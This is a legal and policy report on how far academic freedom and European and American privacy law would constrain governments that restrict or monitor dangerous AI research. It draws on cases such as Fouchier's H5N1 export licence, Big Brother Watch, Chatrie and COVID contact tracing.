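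The EU's Court of Justice enforced Article 13 against Hungary in October 2020, in case C-66/18. A 2017 Hungarian law allowed a university from outside the European Economic Area to operate in Hungary only if its home government signed a treaty with Hungary and the university also taught students in its home country. The law's best-known target was the Central European University in Budapest, which George Soros had founded and which awarded American degrees. Hungary said it was preventing fraud and protecting public order. The Court found that Hungary had not shown a genuine threat, and held that academic freedom protects universities as institutions as well as what individual scholars say. By then the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

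Hungary's evidence was weak, so the case does not show how the Court would treat a government with credible intelligence about espionage or a dangerous algorithm. It does suggest that such a government would have to produce its evidence, and that the ruling might come too late to help the researchers.

Germany's guarantee is stronger still. Article 5(3) of its constitution declares research and teaching free, and unlike several other articles it gives parliament no general power to limit that freedom. Legislators can restrict research only to protect something the constitution also values, such as life or health. Restrictions on AI that could kill large numbers of people would clearly qualify, and the government might not have to prove the danger first. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering partly because scientists had not yet settled the long-term risks.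 In 1978 it had accepted, on a narrow reading, a state law under which university scientists were expected to report results that could endanger lives if misused. German courts would probably uphold a similar duty for AI researchers, but a ban on studying learning algorithms would be much harder to defend.

### Ron Fouchier's export licence

The closest European test of a licence to publish concerned bird flu. By 2011 the H5N1 virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds. That September, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. The change took as few as five mutations.

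According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper but had no law for the purpose. They turned to the EU's export rules, which cover listed pathogens and related technology. Fouchier had submitted the paper to *Science*, an American journal, so sending it there counted as an export. He could have faced up to six years in prison for going ahead without a licence. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012, received the licence three days later, and published in June.

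Fouchier's employer sued anyway, to establish that scientists don't need such licences. Charatsis gives the fullest account of the litigation in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. The dispute centred on two exemptions in the EU rules, for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he was studying how flu viruses come to spread through the air, using methods that other scientists had published years before.

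The district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. It read the exemptions strictly because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The court found that the work was not basic research, because making the virus airborne was a practical goal. It also found that although the methods were known, the team had made new choices and reached new results. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave more weight to preventing proliferation. It also held that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

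In July 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. Because Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, the judges thought he had nothing to gain from a ruling and held that the district court should never have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that researchers would probably still have to ask for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying or after a refusal. Such a case could take years, and few scientists would hold back a paper for that long.

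Licensing did Fouchier little harm, but his case is weak evidence of how a permanent system would work. Officials made their decision in three days, after seven months of international argument had given them plenty of time to think. European virologists estimated that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens. Far more papers propose some improvement in AI training. Scientists on the Dutch academy's side had wanted an independent commission to advise researchers on such risks, but the government rejected the idea in 2014 and left the job to its own offices.

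A European court that followed the Haarlem ruling would probably not exempt a method for training AI models with less computation as basic research, because the method has an obvious practical goal. A paper on the same method would be exempt in the United States, where the exclusion includes applied research and depends mainly on whether the scientists are free to publish. AI researchers in Europe would face this problem only if Europe added learning algorithms to its control list. Fouchier made a similar point about H7N9, another bird flu virus, which he could study freely because it was not on the list.

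### The British and Dutch screening systems

Britain screens people rather than papers through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007. Many foreign postgraduates and, since 2021, foreign researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa to study or work in certain sensitive subjects, including parts of computer science. Officials can refuse someone who might use the knowledge in programmes for weapons of mass destruction or, since 2020, advanced conventional weapons. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt.

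Refusals rose steeply as the scheme expanded. *The Guardian* reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had turned down 1,104 scientists and students in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Refused applicants can ask the office to reconsider, but they cannot appeal to an independent tribunal and may learn little about the reasons. They can ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful, though a student still living abroad would rarely have the money or time. Universities have mainly complained about delays, which can make them lose a candidate even when the application is approved.

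The Netherlands tried to write a broader law and has so far failed. In 2022 it announced a plan to screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields, and in April 2025 it published a bill. AI was among the fields, according to Security Management's *screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*. After advice from the state's lawyer and the national human rights institute, the Dutch government decided that it could not limit the screening to certain foreigners, as Britain does. The bill therefore covered Dutch citizens too, which was fairer but meant many more screenings.

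On 11 June 2026 the Dutch education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament that the broad version of the bill was not feasible. Her letter, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), judges the bill by its effectiveness, workability and proportionality. The main problem was deciding which research groups to cover. Few people have both up-to-date technical knowledge and an understanding of national security, and the government could not bring enough of them together. Without them it would screen far more people than necessary, and the queues would drive talent elsewhere. Even the inspectorate that would have supervised the system wasn't sure what the bill meant by "access" to sensitive technology. Universities would also have had to publish a list of their sensitive groups, which anyone looking for secrets could have used.

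The bill stalled mostly because the government could not define what it wanted to protect. A law on learning algorithms, which have both harmless and dangerous uses, would have the same difficulty. Privacy and legal protection caused less trouble. The data protection authority's advice gave Letschert confidence that the bill struck a reasonable balance on privacy, and judicial bodies supported its arrangements for going to court.

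Letschert is now studying a narrower version. According to Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026), she wants a shorter list of technologies and may leave students out. The Dutch academy and the national research funder welcomed the change but warned that screening could still restrict academic freedom and lead to discrimination. She hopes to report on feasibility in spring 2027. Another option would make universities run their own access checks, but Bergshoeff's *Kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports that RAND Europe's researchers found universities lack the knowledge to do this alone. Huismans, Warnier and colleagues found in *Identiteits- en documentfraude in de context van kennisveiligheid* (2026) that universities already do most of the screening in the Netherlands, Australia, Germany and Sweden, with inconsistent results. Some applicants had left links to military institutions off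 their CVs.

Dutch universities already screen scientists without a screening law. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science (2026) acknowledged that hundreds of collaborations and job applications had not gone ahead on the advice of universities' own security teams. Some institutions told the ministry that this limited their academic freedom, while others said that it protected scholars from covert foreign influence. Screening can do both, but a candidate whom a university quietly drops may be worse off than one whom an official refuses under a statute, because the second would at least have a decision to challenge.

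### How the Pentagon vets the academics it funds

The US Department of Defense has a different source of power over academics, because it pays for their research. It asks them to disclose foreign funding and affiliations, but for years it hardly checked the answers. Military Times reports that the department's inspector general found in May 2025 that two overseers were not enough for more than 27,000 research awards. To check every award once a year, each overseer would have had to check about 54 every working day. About 80% of the Air Force transactions the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could have revealed a conflict of interest.

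The department responded in January 2026 by directing its AI office to find tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to create a common database of research grants. Officials say the tools will assist human reviewers, but won't disclose the criteria or how much each one counts. Under current rules, an academic can't lose funding solely for having written a paper with a scientist in China, but one who lost a grant would struggle to find out whether the software had followed that rule.

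The worry about errors is reasonable. A congressional committee that used AI tools to look for military-funded work with China mistook a Chinese author's paper for a Pentagon project because the paper cited work funded by the US military. The committee also named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities points out that investigators in the China Initiative also confused co-authorship and old affiliations with active partnerships. Software trained on the same kinds of records could repeat these mistakes on every award in the database.

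NSDD-189 offers little help, because it keeps research results open but doesn't entitle anyone to a grant. Scientists who lose Pentagon money can look for another funder, so this control intrudes less than a ban. It would also achieve less if training became cheap, because researchers who need only a gaming computer for their experiments can do without a grant.

### What would be left for an AI researcher

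Academic freedom would probably not stop a government from restricting a learning algorithm if it had good evidence that the algorithm was dangerous. In the United States, academic freedom adds little to ordinary free speech law. NSDD-189 and the export exclusions would slow officials down by requiring them to classify the research or change the rules, but the executive could do much of that without Congress. In the EU, and especially in Germany, judges could do more to shape the controls by demanding a narrow list of restricted research, evidence of danger and a way to appeal. Judging by the Dutch bill, deciding which research is dangerous may delay a government longer than any of these protections would.

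Researchers at AI companies would have even less protection. NSDD-189 covers federally funded research, while companies mostly pay for their own. The export exclusion requires that researchers be free to publish, so it would not cover a training method that a company keeps secret. Germany's guarantee can cover scientists in industry, because the Constitutional Court ties it to doing science and not to holding a university post. But it protects them only against the state, so it would not help an engineer whose employer had agreed to the government's terms and told her to stop her research.

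Letschert sees this gap as a weakness in the screening. Universities and companies often work on the same projects, and she argues that checking only some of the people with access achieves little. She wants the same rules for both. If that meant extending the screening to companies, their researchers would face the same checks as professors but would lack the professors' strongest argument against being screened.

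## How far a state may monitor AI developers under European and American privacy law

Employees of AI companies can seldom invoke academic freedom against the state, but they have the same right to privacy as everyone else. European privacy law lets a government monitor people if it can justify its methods, and judges have accepted some very large surveillance systems on that basis. American law relies more on warrants, which a judge grants when investigators show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Some ways of monitoring AI developers could therefore be lawful in Europe but not in the United States, or the reverse.

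### The European test

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU member. Article 8 protects private life, the home and correspondence, and Article 10 protects free expression. A government may interfere with either right only if the interference has a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee when officials may interfere. The interference must also serve a legitimate aim, such as national security or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society", which means the government must show a pressing need and go no further than that need requires.

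Preventing an AI catastrophe would be a legitimate aim, but the legal basis for monitoring could be harder to establish. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, an international body could keep changing which research it prohibits. If researchers can't foresee what the body will prohibit, they can't foresee what will put them under surveillance.

Most disputes would probably be about whether the monitoring is necessary. Judges ask whether a measure works, whether a less intrusive one would be enough, and what stops officials from abusing it. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some discretion, especially on security threats.

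### What the courts have required

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer, opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him for personal use of its equipment. Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, but the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 by eleven votes to six (*Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

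Companies may still monitor their staff after *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. But the European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts should have established whether Bărbulescu's employer had warned him that it might read his messages, why it needed to, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, stresses that employees keep their right to private life at work.

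The European Court of Human Rights has also accepted surveillance on a much larger scale. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception, in which agencies copied and searched huge amounts of internet traffic. Milford (2021), a barrister, explains that the Court held such a system could in principle be compatible with the Convention. The Court gave states wide discretion over what kind of interception they need, but less over the safeguards.

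In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights treated bulk interception as a series of increasingly intrusive steps, each needing its own safeguards. An agency collects the traffic, searches it with selectors such as email addresses, has analysts read the results, and then keeps or shares them. The Court faulted Britain because no independent body authorised interception, warrant applications left out the categories of selectors, and agencies could search for an identifiable person without prior internal approval. Voorhoof (2021) reports in *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* that the system also violated Article 10 because it did too little to protect journalists' sources.

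*Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned encryption. Russia had listed the messaging service Telegram under a law that required it to store its users' communications (van 't Schip and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2024). In 2017 the security service demanded the means to decrypt the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, another user, challenged the demand.

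The Strasbourg court ruled for him. It objected to the storage of everyone's communications, to the security services' direct access without adequate safeguards, and to the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. The judges concluded that these measures "cannot be regarded as necessary in a democratic society" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *European Court of Human Rights*). Russia had already left the Convention system, so the ruling matters mainly for governments that still accept the Court's authority.

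The EU's own Court of Justice has set stricter limits on storing data. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) dealt with French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies keep traffic and location data on all their customers. Such data shows who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. According to the Court's *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation* (2020), EU law forbids governments from requiring general and indiscriminate retention of this data to fight crime or as a routine security measure.

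The Court of Justice of the European Union allows a government to order general retention only while it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must have a time limit, which the government can extend, and a court or independent body must be able to review and overturn it. Retention targeted at particular groups or places is easier to justify.

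French law also required companies to run algorithms over their customers' traffic data to look for signs of terrorism. The EU Court of Justice allowed this only under a similar threat and with independent review. The criteria had to be specific and reliable, and a human had to re-examine every positive result before anyone acted against the person it identified. A government that wanted to use software to look for restricted AI research would have to meet at least these conditions.

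The time limit may protect people less than it seems to. In 2021 France's highest administrative court accepted that the country's long-running terrorist threat justified general retention of communications data, and the government has since renewed its one-year orders. A government could make the same argument about AI for as long as anyone might discover a dangerous algorithm.

### What changes when a government invokes national security

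EU privacy law applies whenever a government makes a company collect, keep or hand over data, even for an intelligence agency. The EU Court of Justice held this in *La Quadrature du Net*, rejecting governments' argument that the law did not apply because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Rojszczak adds in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data* that judges can still assess whether a government has invoked the national security exception legitimately.

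EU data protection law does not apply when a state intercepts communications with its own equipment and imposes no duties on companies. National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights still do. Under the Convention, national security may justify an interference, but judges can still review it, which is why the European Court of Human Rights could review surveillance by British intelligence agencies in *Big Brother Watch*. If a government ordered an AI company to scan prompts, both that court and the Court of Justice of the EU could review the order. If its intelligence agencies broke into the company's network instead, the Court of Justice probably could not review the operation, but the Court of Human Rights could.

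A government could also declare an emergency. Article 15 lets states suspend some Convention rights, including privacy and free expression, during a war or other emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In *A. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain had faced such an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and held that a state need not wait for a disaster before acting. But it ruled that Britain had acted disproportionately by detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial while leaving British suspects free. A government could therefore act on a credible prediction about AI, but its measures would still have to be proportionate.

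### Work computers at declared laboratories

Scher's catalogue of ways to verify restrictions includes having inspectors install software on work computers at laboratories that have declared their AI research. The software might, for example, log training runs, code changes and large file transfers for 2,000 employees. European courts would probably accept this if the law limited inspectors to those records, because the monitoring would cover a small group whose work carries a particular risk, and the employees would know about it.

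The inspectors would be officials, so the state itself would be interfering with privacy. It would need a statute to do this, since a company's computer policy would not be enough. But the European Court of Human Rights has been fairly tolerant of searches of work equipment. In *Libert v. France* (2018), a state-owned railway company had opened files on an employee's work computer that he had not properly marked as private. The Court found no violation, partly because French law protected files that were properly marked.

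The conclusion would change if the software took continuous screenshots or let inspectors browse employees' messages at will, because *Bărbulescu* would count heavily against such a programme. Employees also use work time to write to doctors, lawyers and union representatives, and some may contact journalists about dangers at the company. If inspectors could read those messages, the programme would threaten journalists' sources as well as employees' privacy, and it could deter whistleblowers.

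To be reasonably safe in court, the government should tell employees exactly what the monitoring software records and give inspectors only technical logs at first. An independent official should have to approve any request to read a document or message, and confidential communications should be off limits. Inspectors should delete logs after a few months unless they have opened a case. An accused employee should see the evidence and be able to appeal to a tribunal.

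If training needed so little computing power that researchers could do the forbidden work on a gaming computer at home, monitoring their office computers would catch mainly the careless. That would weaken the justification for this programme, because a judge might ask whether catching them was worth the intrusion.

### Automated reading of every prompt

To stop people from using AI models for restricted research, a government could order AI companies to scan every prompt with software. The government would argue that this hardly affects privacy, because the software discards almost all prompts and officials see only the suspicious ones. *Big Brother Watch* gives that argument some support, since the Court treated automatic collection as less intrusive than an analyst reading someone's messages.

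It would probably fail anyway as a permanent rule. The exceptions in *La Quadrature du Net* cover traffic and location data, whereas prompts are content, and often very personal. In 2015 the Luxembourg court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy, which no security aim can justify. A government could argue that officials don't have general access if they see only flagged prompts, but the software would still examine what everybody wrote, and officials could change what it looked for without users noticing.

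AI companies would not be exempt from these rules just because a chatbot isn't a messaging service. JD Supra reports that the EU's Court of Justice extended the principles of *La Quadrature du Net* to retention duties for other online services, including cloud providers.

The software would also raise far more false alarms than real ones unless it were extraordinarily accurate. To use invented figures, suppose Europeans send 500 million prompts a day, and 500 of them seek help with restricted research. If the software caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless prompts, it would find 450 genuine cases and about 500,000 false ones. At two minutes per case, human reviewers would need nearly 17,000 hours a day, or more than 2,000 people working full time.

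Most people wrongly flagged would be students, programmers and scientists asking legitimate questions about machine learning. Some would stop asking, which is a problem for freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights even if nobody reads their prompts.

A narrower rule would stand a much better chance in court than one that covered everybody indefinitely, which almost certainly would not survive. A government could require checks only on accounts that use a model to run large numbers of training experiments, or on a few models that are unusually good at AI research. A court could approve the categories the software looks for and let the order lapse after, say, six months. Company staff could review flagged prompts without seeing the user's name, which officials would learn only if an independent body agreed. An order like this might survive if the government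 also had evidence of a present threat.

### The EU's attempt to scan private messages

The EU has debated a similar measure since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law to find child sexual abuse material in private messages. The original draft covered end-to-end encrypted services through client-side scanning, in which software on a phone or computer checks content before encryption. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that the European Parliament rejected this, as did the member states after years of negotiation.

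Until April 2026, a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules allowed companies to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, and some did. According to KOSMO's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz*, 314 members of the Parliament voted on 9 July to reject reviving the exemption and 276 voted against rejection, which needed 360 votes to pass. The Parliament did exclude end-to-end encrypted communications from the revived exemption, including content that a user has not yet sent. Governments accepted this exclusion, and The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* gives the new expiry date as 3 April 2028.

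The permanent law was still unsettled in early December. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) described the main dispute in June. Governments wanted to let services voluntarily scan all users, while the Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects. A sixth round of talks in late September failed to settle the matter, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). In November the Parliament's negotiators still insisted on a judge's approval and on limiting searches to known material.

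Ireland, which was chairing the governments' side, hoped to finish on 8 December. Rudl cites a leaked German diplomatic letter saying that Ireland was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of the Parliament's political groups directly, though Ireland denied having contacted them. On 2 December, O'Keeffe (2026) reported in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, was still pressing the Irish government for an agreement.

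Scanning for AI research would be harder to defend than scanning for child abuse images. Nearly everyone agrees that companies should remove those images, and software can recognise known ones by comparing them with a database of digital fingerprints. Software could also look for copies of stolen model weights or a banned program, but someone could evade detection by changing the weights slightly or rewriting the code. A new learning algorithm would not be in the database, so software would have to judge what a piece of writing or code means, which is more intrusive and less reliable than matching a picture.

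### Scanning personal devices

Compulsory scanning of everyone's phones and computers would be the hardest of these measures to defend. It would reach unsent drafts, family photographs and medical records as well as code. Unlike prompts, which pass through a company, many of these files never leave the owner's home. *Podchasov* concerned communications, but the court's objection to weakening everyone's security to investigate a few suspects applies here too. A scanner on every device would be an attractive target for criminals and foreign spies.

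The government would also struggle to show that the scanner worked, because someone building a dangerous model could remove it, use an older computer or disconnect the machine from the internet. The government would then be monitoring millions of law-abiding people and missing the determined developer, so the programme would be very hard to justify as necessary. Even if one laptop could train a model that might kill millions, judges would ask why the government had not tried something less intrusive, such as limits on consumer graphics cards.

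Different rules apply to searching a particular suspect's computer. In 2008 Germany's Constitutional Court recognised a right to the confidentiality and integrity of personal computer systems. It still allowed secret remote searches when facts pointed to a specific danger to lives or to the foundations of the state, normally with a judge's prior approval. A government with evidence that someone was training a dangerous model at home could probably meet that test. It would need to name the person and the device, avoid private material where possible, and tell the person about the search once this would no longer endanger the investigation.

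Those safeguards could make individual searches lawful, but they would not make it lawful to put a scanner on every device, because the scanner's purpose is to search people whom nobody suspects.

### What the Fourth Amendment protects

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant, which requires probable cause and a specific description of what they may search. But in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some information they give to a company, such as bank records and the phone numbers they dial. European law has no equivalent of this "third-party doctrine".

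The Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that police had conducted a search when they obtained seven days of a suspect's phone location records from his network. On 29 June 2026 it went further in a case about a Virginia bank robbery. Police had used a warrant to make Google identify phones within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime, and the search led them to Okello Chatrie.

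The US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) held that obtaining Chatrie's phone location data was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours of his movements. The majority reasoned that people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones in ordinary ways. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The vote was 6–3, but WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that Justice Elena Kagan wrote for only five of the six, herself included.

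*Chatrie* probably helps people who use AI models. Kagan compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. A long conversation with a chatbot about someone's marriage or unpublished research is more like those files than like a dialled phone number. But the ruling was about location data, and courts could still treat prompts differently. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that Pennsylvania's highest court had earlier found that users generally lack a reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

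A US government that ordered companies to read every prompt could also cite *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) to argue that a filter reveals only illegal research. In that case, the Supreme Court allowed police to have a drug-sniffing dog inspect a car during a lawful traffic stop, without suspecting drugs, because the dog would reveal only contraband. The comparison is weak because software has to examine lawful writing to decide what is suspicious, and it will often be wrong. Half a million false alarms a day would seriously undermine the claim that the filter reveals only illegal research.

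Voluntary scanning is easier in the United States than in the EU, where email and messaging companies needed a special exemption to do it. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't apply when a company searches its own systems on its own initiative and reports what it finds. A US government could therefore learn a great deal from willing AI companies. But if it pressed them too hard, a court might decide that they were acting as its agents and that the Fourth Amendment applied to their searches.

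An American government could also monitor declared laboratories more closely than a European one could. Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), officials may inspect some closely regulated businesses without a warrant. In 2015 the Supreme Court counted only four such industries, including mining and firearms dealing, so AI companies might not qualify. But Congress could authorize inspection warrants that don't require evidence of a crime, or make monitoring a condition of government contracts. Employees would have few grounds to object if their employer had agreed to the monitoring and had told them that inspectors could see what they did on its computers. A European court would still ask whether monitoring each kind of data was necessary.

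American law would be at least as strict as European law about monitoring personal devices. The Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Scanning everybody's phone without suspicion would be much more intrusive, and close to the general searches that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The main gap is at the border, where officials can search travellers' phones without a warrant, so a researcher returning from a conference abroad would have less protection there than at home.

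An American investigator generally needs a judge's approval and probable cause to read a suspect's stored messages. In Europe, an independent body that isn't a court can sometimes give approval, and under *Big Brother Watch* an agency may collect communications in bulk before it has a suspect. European judges would examine the safeguards around the whole programme more closely than American judges would, but a European government with good safeguards might be able to collect more than the American government.

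### Foreign researchers and Section 702

European and American privacy law differ most in their treatment of foreigners. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that the agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year. They also collect messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI can search the collected messages for Americans' communications without showing a court probable cause.

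Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lapsed on 12 June 2026, after the House of Representatives rejected a temporary extension by 218 votes to 198. Surveillance continued because a court had approved it in March for another year, according to WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. The government can still seek individual court orders, since Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) notes that the lapse left the act's other surveillance powers in force.

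Congress had still not renewed Section 702 by mid-November. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to revive it through the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority could reform it. Two days later, Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, named the Democrats Jim Himes and Mark Warner as leading supporters of early renewal.

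American officials could lawfully target an AI researcher in Berlin for surveillance if they expected her messages to contain foreign intelligence. If she used an American AI service, they could probably make the company hand over her prompts too. The Supreme Court has held that the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the country. The European Court of Human Rights takes a broader view of privacy rights, holding in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023) that people living abroad could rely on Article 8 when British agencies intercepted their communications in Britain.

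An AI developer would find it easier to challenge surveillance in Europe than in the United States. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court refused to hear a challenge to Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that it has been used against them. The applicant in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) won even though he was not one of the six Telegram users the Russian security service had asked about.

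## What COVID-19 contact tracing showed about tolerance for emergency surveillance

Surveillance that courts allow can still fail if the public won't accept it. The best recent evidence on what people will accept comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments began using phones to trace who had been near whom. Most people polled said they would give up some rights to protect public health, but within a year or so, regulators, judges and legislators had cut back several tracking systems.

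### Where the records went

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has recently been near, so that they can isolate before infecting others. Health workers used to do this by interviewing patients, which is slow and depends on memory. Phones are faster, but how much privacy people lose depends on who gets the records.

The most private apps keep records of contacts on the phone, so the government never learns who met whom. Each phone broadcasts random codes over Bluetooth and stores the codes it receives from nearby phones. If a user tests positive and agrees to report it, a server publishes the codes her phone has sent. Other phones check these against the codes they have stored and warn their owners of any match.

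Other apps send the records to a central server, so officials can see a patient's contacts and call them. Some governments didn't need an app because they could demand records from mobile networks, which show roughly where every phone is, and from card companies, which show where customers pay. People can decline to install an app, but to avoid this tracking they would have to leave their phones and cards at home.

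### Compulsory tracking in South Korea and Israel

After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, South Korea's parliament let health officials obtain patients' phone locations and card payments without a court order, so officials already had these powers when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Tracers also used security camera recordings, according to *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*, a review of the research.

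Officials then published where patients had been, so that others could check whether they had crossed paths with them. Early alerts gave a patient's age, sex and movements in such detail that strangers could sometimes identify the person and speculate about their private life. South Korea's human rights commission objected on 9 March 2020. Within days the disease control agency told local authorities to leave out home addresses and, in general, the names of workplaces. Later guidance excluded age and sex too. These changes did not limit the information officials could collect.

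Israel traced contacts through the Shin Bet, its domestic security service, which already held a database of phone records for fighting terrorism. From mid-March 2020, the agency worked out where each infected person had been in the previous 14 days and who had spent more than 15 minutes near them. These contacts received text messages ordering them to isolate. Isaac Amit, a Supreme Court judge quoted by WUNC (2021), wrote that no other Western democracy had used its secret service against the virus.

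The Supreme Court of Israel first ruled on the tracking in April 2020, in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*. The judges accepted the government's decision because the danger was urgent, but said that tracking could continue only if parliament passed a temporary law. They also required journalists' consent before tracking them, to protect their sources. Deputy President Hanan Melcer relied on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against an enormous but uncertain harm before they have the facts. President Esther Hayut warned of a slippery slope towards using invasive methods without justification.

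Tracking stopped in June and resumed in July under a new law that let the government authorise it for up to 21 days at a time. The government renewed it almost automatically, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). Israel Hayom's *Israel to halt sweeping COVID-19 cellphone surveillance* (2020) reported that a cabinet panel decided in December to stop general tracking when the law expired in January. But parliament also dissolved in December, after failing to pass a budget. The dissolution automatically extended the law, and tracking continued.

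On 1 March 2021 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to one that the government had used the law too broadly. From 14 March the Shin Bet could trace only the contacts of patients who refused to answer health officials' questions. According to Ynet, the judges said prolonged use had turned an unusual, short-term event into "a worrying practice".

Estimates of the system's accuracy vary widely. *Best Practice Guidance* reports that it identified 36.8% of the cases notified in its first month, with a false-positive rate of 5%. But according to Verfassungsblog, about 40% of the isolation messages were found to be unjustified when examined, for instance because the system had wrongly classed neighbours on different floors as close contacts. The two error rates may not be comparable, because the second might cover only messages that somebody had asked officials to check. Even a 5% error rate is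 high when each error confines a healthy person to their home.

### Singapore's promise about the data

Singapore launched TraceTogether, the first national contact-tracing app, on 20 March 2020. It kept Bluetooth records on the user's phone or on a small token, and health officials downloaded them if the user tested positive. The privacy statement said the data would be used only for contact tracing.

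On 4 January 2021 a member of Singapore's parliament asked whether the police could use data from TraceTogether, the country's contact tracing programme. Tan (2021) answered for the government in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* that the police had the power to obtain any data, including TraceTogether data, for criminal investigations. CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* adds that this power also covered the national check-in system and a tracing device made for migrant workers.

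Four days later, in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the government admitted it had been wrong not to say so. In February it introduced an urgent bill that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, such as terrorism, kidnapping and rape. An official who misused the data could go to prison for two years. The minister responsible took the blame for the error but said it would be "unconscionable" to hold back police work, according to TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021).

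The published figures do not show people abandoning the system in large numbers. The ministry's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) says that more than 80% of the population had downloaded the app or collected a token by 1 February. It also says that digital tools cut the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. But the 80% includes anyone who had stopped using the app or token, and people later needed one or the other to enter many public places.

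### Two voluntary apps

Norway's first app, Smittestopp, was voluntary but collected far more data than Singapore's. From 16 April 2020 it sent every user's GPS location and Bluetooth contacts to a central server, whether the user was infected or not. In June the data protection authority said it intended to ban this. It thought the benefit did not justify the intrusion, because few Norwegians were infected and too few were using the app for it to help much. The public health institute stopped collecting data and deleted what it had. In December it launched a new app that kept the records on the user's phone.

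The app for England and Wales worked that way from its launch in September 2020. Chris Wymant and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2021, found that about 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used it regularly over the following three months, and that it sent about 1.7 million warnings. They estimated that the app prevented about 284,000 cases by modelling how many of the people warned were infected and how well they isolated, and about 594,000 by comparing similar neighbouring areas with different uptake.

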